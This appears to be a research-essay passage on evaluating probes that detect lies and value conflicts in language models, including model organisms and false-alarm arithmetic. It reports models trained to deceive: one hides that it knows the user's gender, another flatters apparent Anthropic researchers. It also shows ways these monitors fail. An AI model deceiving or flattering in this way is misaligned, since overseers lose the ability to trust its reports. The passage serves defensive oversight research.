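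Research on lie detection shows how badly a measure can fail on new data. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies that prompts instructed models to tell with lies that other models had learned to tell through fine-tuning. One detector, the Apollo probe, reads activations while the model replies. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when answering unrelated questions.

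| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | ROC AUC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model, so a change in the format of the activations can't explain the drop. The ROC AUC shows that the probes still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. Much of the drop came from the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations. Anyone evaluating a conflict measure should therefore carry the threshold over unchanged and report both the ROC AUC and the performance at that threshold.

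Detectors can also learn the wrong property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then presented the answers "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. In Llama 3.3 70B, seven of eight earlier probes tended to rate the false answers as more truthful, with ROC AUCs from 0.03 to 0.39. A conflict detector could similarly learn to track whether a response obeys an instruction, because in nearly every conflict prompt one response does and the other doesn't.

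The researchers largely fixed the problem by adding training examples whose system prompts require a wrong answer. Their new probe scored 1.000 on this test and on two others for known confusions. But a probe can pass these tests and still fail on others. In Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three, but only 0.171 on true and false statements that followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

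A single measure may not suit every kind of conflict. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the best general-purpose probe for deception raised ROC AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised it by 0.108. The format of the conversation also matters, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, where a user might wear down a refusal.

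Refitting a learned measure for each new set of prompts can also make its results unreliable. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of a system prompt. When he refitted a truth probe for each variant, its ROC AUC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a single probe fitted once stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The wide range came from the refitting, not from what the model represented. The evaluator should therefore use the same direction for every topic. Each model needs its own direction because coordinates don't correspond between models, but the evaluator can still fix the formula, the type of training data and the relative depth of the layers.

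If the measure works when users suggest wrong facts but fails on flattery and harmful requests, it may still be useful for factual questions, but it would be hard to defend as a general sign that values and instructions conflict.

### Models trained with a known aim

All six tests would be easier with models whose inclinations the researcher knows. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to behave in a particular undesirable way so that they can study it. *AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 of them, covering 14 hidden behaviours, including sycophantic deference. An especially relevant organism, trained by Cooney and colleagues, gives uncritical praise when the user appears to be a researcher at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. An evaluator could show it the same essay twice, once from an apparent Anthropic researcher and once from another user, and compare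 the paths.

Some model organisms do not reliably show their documented behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

Even a reliable behaviour may not involve conflict. Training a model to praise researchers may replace its habit of giving balanced feedback, leaving no competing tendency when it flatters them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a similar point about lies, which a model may produce as a conditioned reflex, without believing the opposite.

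Cooney and colleagues dealt with this by looking for the belief in the model's written reasoning. One of their models learned that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender and should hide it, then says it has no information. It also uses the belief elsewhere, such as by choosing feminine verb forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. Across the two gender-secret models built on Qwen 3.6 27B, the trained belief showed up in 78 percent of new situations of this kind.

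That is good evidence that the model has the information and a reason to withhold it, which is fairly close to having two supported responses. But the check is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Likewise, a set of conflicts verified in written reasoning would leave out every conflict the model doesn't write about.

Smith and colleagues describe a case that arose without special training. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it had done so to disrupt the plan. Smith and colleagues read this as a compromise between refusing and following the format instruction. Such replies would be promising test cases, although the explanation comes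 after the letter and so may not describe what produced it.

The way researchers train a model organism also affects how easily they can read its activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched them for how often the quirk appeared. Methods for reading activations still worked much better on some models than on others. Models that acquired the quirk during a normal stage of training were often harder to read than models that acquired it in a separate step afterwards, which is the usual way to build model organisms. A conflict measure that works only on organisms built the usual way may therefore be detecting traces of the extra training.

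*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends comparing each model organism with the model it came from to check that it shows the behaviour and is still as capable. Six earlier projects in its review measured how often the behaviour occurred, but only one fully reported whether the activations still looked natural. This gap is serious for curvature measures because ordinary chat training changed Ruddell's readings for Mistral about fiftyfold.

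A more informative model organism would let researchers vary the strength of the conflict. They could take a model that reliably gives honest feedback, train several copies on different numbers of flattering replies, and measure all of them on the same essays. If the signal measures conflict, it should be weak in the copy that never flatters, strongest in copies that flatter about half the time, and weak again in those that always do. If it instead rises steadily with the amount of training, it measures flattery or the training itself.

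### What an alarm is worth

A detector that passes every test could still be wrong in most of its alarms, because real conflicts are probably rare. Suppose 1 percent of prompts involve a conflict, and the detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 prompts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No conflict | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
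| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90, or about 15 percent, are correct. On a test set where half the prompts involve a conflict, 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so results from balanced test sets are a poor guide to performance in use. At a base rate of 1 percent, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for half the alarms to be correct.

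A second check on the flagged prompts would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would keep 81 of the 90 real conflicts and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. A different curvature formula applied to the same path would not be independent, because a long prompt or an odd word could distort both results. Rewording the prompt, or adding pressure to see whether the answer changes, would be a more independent check.

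### When the detector is silent

In the table, only 10 of the 9,415 prompts without an alarm involve a conflict, but this assumes that the detector still catches 90 percent of conflicts. On trained lies, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52. If its false alarm rate had stayed at the intended 1 percent, it would have caught only about 5 percent of the lies. A detector with those rates would miss 95 of the 100 conflicts, and a prompt without an alarm would have a 0.96 percent chance of involving a conflict, compared with 1 percent before anyone ran the detector.

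When the detector finds no conflict, the model's behaviour doesn't show whether the detector is right. A model may refuse or comply with a harmful request because it has almost no tendency to do otherwise, but it could also do either after a conflict that the detector missed. A model that gives harmful help without conflict is at least as worrying for safety as one that hesitates, and even a perfect conflict detector would never flag it.

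A probe can miss a conflict even when the activations contain enough information to detect it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it in three other settings, including false reports about insider trading. In every setting, the activations contained enough information to separate honest replies from deceptive ones, even within the 100 main directions of the role-play data. A probe that performs poorly in a new setting may therefore be using the wrong directions.

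Different conflicts may also have no internal pattern in common. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that looks up each reply in an enormous table. Some of the replies might count as deceptive, but the program would retrieve them the same way as the rest. Their less artificial example is a chess program that often uses a certain tactic without representing it anywhere, because the tactic emerges from a general search for good moves. Language models don't work like either program, but a model could similarly settle a conflict over flattery and a conflict over a dangerous request by unrelated means, and a detector built on one would miss the other. If the detector doesn't flag a refusal, a developer still has to reword the request and push harder to find out whether the refusal holds.
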